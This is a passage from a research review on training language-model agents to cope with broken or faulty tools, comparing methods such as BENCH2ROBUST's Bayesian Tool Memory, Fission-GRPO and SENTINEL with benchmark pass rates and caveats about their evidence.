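Chen and colleagues at Amazon, a different group, trained Qwen3-4B-Thinking on the broken tools of their BENCH2ROBUST benchmark. Each task has eight clean and eight faulty rollouts, and the system pools all 16 when it computes advantages. Their schedule increases the number of faults and also changes what the model has to do about them:

| Phase | Random faults per task, at most | Retrying is enough | Must switch tools | Impossible |
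|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 2 | 80% | 20% | 0% |
| 3 | 5 | 60% | 40% | 0% |
| 4 | 5 | 40% | 50% | 10% |
| 5 | 5 | 30% | 45% | 25% |

The model moves to the next phase when it reaches certain thresholds. To leave phases 2 and 3, for example, it must switch tools in more than 25% of cases and pass more than 25% of tasks. A model that fails nearly everything can't meet these thresholds, so they avoid one weakness of NoisyAgent's rule.

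Random attempts rarely included a successful recovery, so the researchers added advice to the model's system prompt during training. They call this text Bayesian Tool Memory. An entry could look like this (the numbers are invented):

```text
get_order_details
  chance that the task still succeeds after: timeout 0.58, rejected login 0.31
  alternative: get_orders_for_user (0.50, gives a summary only)
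```

Under the fixed rules listed below these entries, the model should retry a failed tool at least once, check that an alternative tool returned every field it needs, and transfer the customer to a person only after trying the other options.

The probabilities are estimated from counts of successes and failures. If the counts start at one imaginary success and one imaginary failure, and the untrained model then completes 6 of 10 tasks in which the tool timed out, the estimate is (6 + 1) / (10 + 2) ≈ 0.58. Each estimate for switching tools is based on only 6 to 20 cases. With three successes in six cases, the estimate is 0.50, but the true rate could plausibly be between 0.18 and 0.82.

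These numbers measure how often the whole task succeeded after an error, which depends on the task's difficulty and on what the untrained model did next, as well as on whether retrying works. If that model usually gave up after a rejected login, the memory would record a low chance of recovery and could lead the trained model to give up too.

### Written advice against training

The researchers tested the model on 402 retail tasks held out of both the training and the memory. They repeated the experiment with Qwen3-8B. The table shows pass rates in per cent.

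| Version | 4B, working tools | 4B, faults | 4B, faults, extra tools available | 8B, faults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 64.3 | 20.1 | 31.9 | 33.3 |
| Trained, no memory in the test | 64.5 | 26.4 | 38.8 | 37.4 |
| Untrained, with memory | 65.3 | 36.9 | 43.6 | 39.3 |
| Trained, with memory | 63.9 | 40.8 | 45.5 | 41.4 |

Under faults, adding the memory improved the untrained 4B model's score by 16.8 points. Training improved the score by 6.3 points when the model was tested without the memory, but by only 3.9 points when it was tested with it. When the model had both the memory and extra tools, training added 1.9 points, which is within the variation between test runs. A developer who wants to fix this model's recovery problem should therefore try a better prompt first.

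Most of the memory's benefit seems to come from the fixed advice, which consists of the rules and the list of alternatives. On the full set of 1,339 retail tasks, the untrained model passed 23.2% under faults. Adding only the recorded probabilities raised this to 24.9%, adding only the fixed advice raised it to 33.7%, and adding both raised it to 37.8%. The advice probably helps because it corrects this model's habit of giving up early. On the held-out tasks with faults, the average attempt grew from 10.3 to 12.8 steps, and token use rose from about 70,000 to 110,000.

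The pass rates in the table also benefit from feedback during testing. After each task, the system updated the memory's probabilities according to whether the benchmark had marked the task as passed. A deployed system might not have this feedback, since a real customer-service agent often doesn't find out whether it solved the problem. On the full task set, these updates raised the pass rate from 37.8% to 41.6%, so most of the gain doesn't depend on them.

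The memory raised pass rates by 18 to 25 points after timeouts, rate limits, server errors and malformed responses, but lowered the rate from 33.8% to 29.2% when tools returned wrong values. Training then raised the wrong-value rate to 39.8%. Advice on retrying is little use when nothing in the output shows that a tool has failed. Training may have taught the model to check values more carefully, but the pass rates alone can't confirm this.

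Training and memory together helped less when faults were rarer, as they would be in most services. With faults on 5% of calls instead of 40%, the combination raised the pass rate from 53.2% to 62.2%, close to the roughly 64% the model achieves when the tools work.

Chen and colleagues also report that ordinary SFT and GRPO left robustness almost unchanged, with pass rates of 24.0% and 23.0% on the full set, while their complete system reached 45.9%. But only the complete system could use the memory during testing, and the memory alone accounts for most of the difference. They didn't train a model on the same faulty tasks without the memory, so it is unclear whether training needed it.

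### Transfer to other domains

The model trained only on retail tasks, so its results elsewhere show how far the learned behaviour carries over. These are pass rates under faults:

| Version | Airline (584 tasks) | BFCL multi-turn (200) | Telecom (114) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 30.7 | 13.5 | 19.3 |
| Trained, no memory in the test | 33.4 | 15.0 | 20.2 |
| Untrained, with memory for that domain | 36.6 | 16.5 | 21.1 |
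| Both | 39.7 | 18.5 | 21.9 |

Training alone added only three tasks on BFCL, one on Telecom and 2.7 points on Airline. These gains are small enough to be chance, so they are consistent with either a modest general improvement or none.

### Collapse without a drift penalty

BENCH2ROBUST's training collapsed within 25 to 30 iterations, with a repetition rate above 80%, when Chen and colleagues removed the drift penalty of the original GRPO. This penalty is also called a KL penalty, after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ.

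The collapse happens even though their reward already gives zero to any rollout with four or more identical calls. A plausible explanation is that once nearly every rollout repeats itself, all the rewards in a group are zero, and only the KL penalty can still move the model away from repeating calls.

Training with faults doesn't always need this penalty. NoisyAgent trained for 100 steps with the penalty's weight set to zero and did not report a collapse. The two systems differ in model, reward and learning rate, among other things, so it is hard to tell which difference kept NoisyAgent stable.

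### Turning failed calls into recovery tasks

A model also makes its own errors, such as calls with invalid arguments. Ordinary GRPO doesn't necessarily eliminate them, because a rollout with a bad call still earns the full reward if the final answer is right. *rStar2-Agent* (2025), a report on training a model to use coding tools, found that under ordinary GRPO, the share of tool calls with errors in correctly answered rollouts fell at first and then plateaued at a significant level.

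Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Tool Use via FISSION-GRPO*, use such errors as new training tasks. Their method has three steps:

1. The model attempts a task eight times, and GRPO updates it as usual.
2. The system picks out the attempts that have an invalid format or don't fully match the reference call. It adds an error message to each one.
3. The model continues from the failed call and its error message several times. GRPO compares these continuations with one another in a second update.

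Suppose all eight attempts at the share-price task pass "Tesla" instead of a ticker. Ordinary GRPO provides no training signal because all eight rewards are identical. If the model then receives an error message and corrects the call in three of eight continuations, each success gets an advantage of about +1.29 and each failure about −0.77. The system uses the most recent errors first, so the model trains on mistakes it still makes.

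When a call has a valid format, a fine-tuned Qwen3-32B writes the error message. Qwen3-32B sees the reference call, so its messages could leak the answer. Two people rated 100 messages and judged 96% of them free of leaks. But the paper's example of a message that reveals nothing, "parameter status expects value OPEN", gives the model being trained the exact value to write.

To separate the effect of these messages from that of the extra practice, Zhang and colleagues trained another version in which every error had the same generic message. The table shows scores on the multi-turn tasks in BFCL v4.

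| Model | Untrained | GRPO | Fission, generic message | Fission, specific message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 7.8 | 17.1 | 17.8 | 20.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | 19.4 | 36.4 | 37.3 | 40.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 28.8 | 42.8 | 44.0 | 46.8 |

Generic messages added 0.6 to 1.3 points to GRPO's scores, while specific ones added 3.3 to 4.5. Most of the benefit therefore comes from the information that the specific messages contain from the reference call. For the 8B model, the chance of succeeding after at least one error rose by 5.7 points on average, and the chance of succeeding without any error rose by 1.75.

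Fission-GRPO scored higher than GRPO when both had the same number of updates, so extra updates alone don't explain the gain. With 432 updates each, Fission-GRPO scored 46.75 and GRPO 41.75. With 312 each, the scores were 46.12 and 43.75. This comparison leaves out the compute used to run the model that writes the messages.

Results on customer-service tasks were more mixed. On the retail tasks in the original τ-Bench, the 8B model scored 39.1 with GRPO and 51.3 with Fission-GRPO. Fission-GRPO also outperformed GRPO in all three domains of τ²-Bench, but Dr.GRPO, a simpler variant of GRPO, scored higher than Fission-GRPO on the retail and airline tasks.

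In one case from Zhang and colleagues, a model moves a file and later gets a "No such file" error when it tries to search the file. The GRPO model guesses a path and then invents a parameter, while the Fission-GRPO model looks for where the file is and continues from there.

It is less clear that the method prepares a model for broken tools. Every recovery task starts with a call the system has marked as wrong, so training rewards the model for changing it. Like COVERT's mock environment, this could teach the model to rewrite correct calls when a tool is only briefly down.

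### Choosing tasks by their failures

*SENTINEL* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to whole tasks. A language model looks for recurring mistakes in failed rollouts, such as choosing the wrong variant of a product. Another model then writes tasks likely to provoke the same mistakes, and the agent trains on these tasks with GRPO.

On τ²-Bench's retail tasks, Qwen3-4B-Thinking scored 66.4% before training, 69.0% after reinforcement learning on general tasks and 74.9% after training with SENTINEL. The gap between the two methods was larger when supervised fine-tuning came first. Fine-tuning raised the score to 74.3%. From there, reinforcement learning on general tasks lowered it to 68.1%, while SENTINEL raised it to 78.1%. This suggests that well-chosen tasks matter more as a model improves, though the evidence comes from one model and one domain. SENTINEL injects no tool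 faults, so its results concern the model's own mistakes.

### Evidence from a much larger model

The models in these experiments have at most 32 billion parameters. The *LongCat-Flash-Thinking-2601 Technical Report* (2026), from the Chinese company Meituan, describes noise training for a model with 560 billion parameters, about 27 billion of them active for each token. Several of NoisyAgent's authors also work at Meituan. The LongCat team analysed faults in real environments, added several types at several levels of severity to the training environments, and increased the noise gradually. They report that this substantially improved robustness.

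The report shows that a developer considered the method worth using at this scale. The model scored 88.2% on τ²-Bench and 29.3% on VitaBench, but these scores can't show how much the noise contributed, because training also included synthetic tool-use records, more than 10,000 environments in over 20 domains, and a step that merged several specialist models into one.
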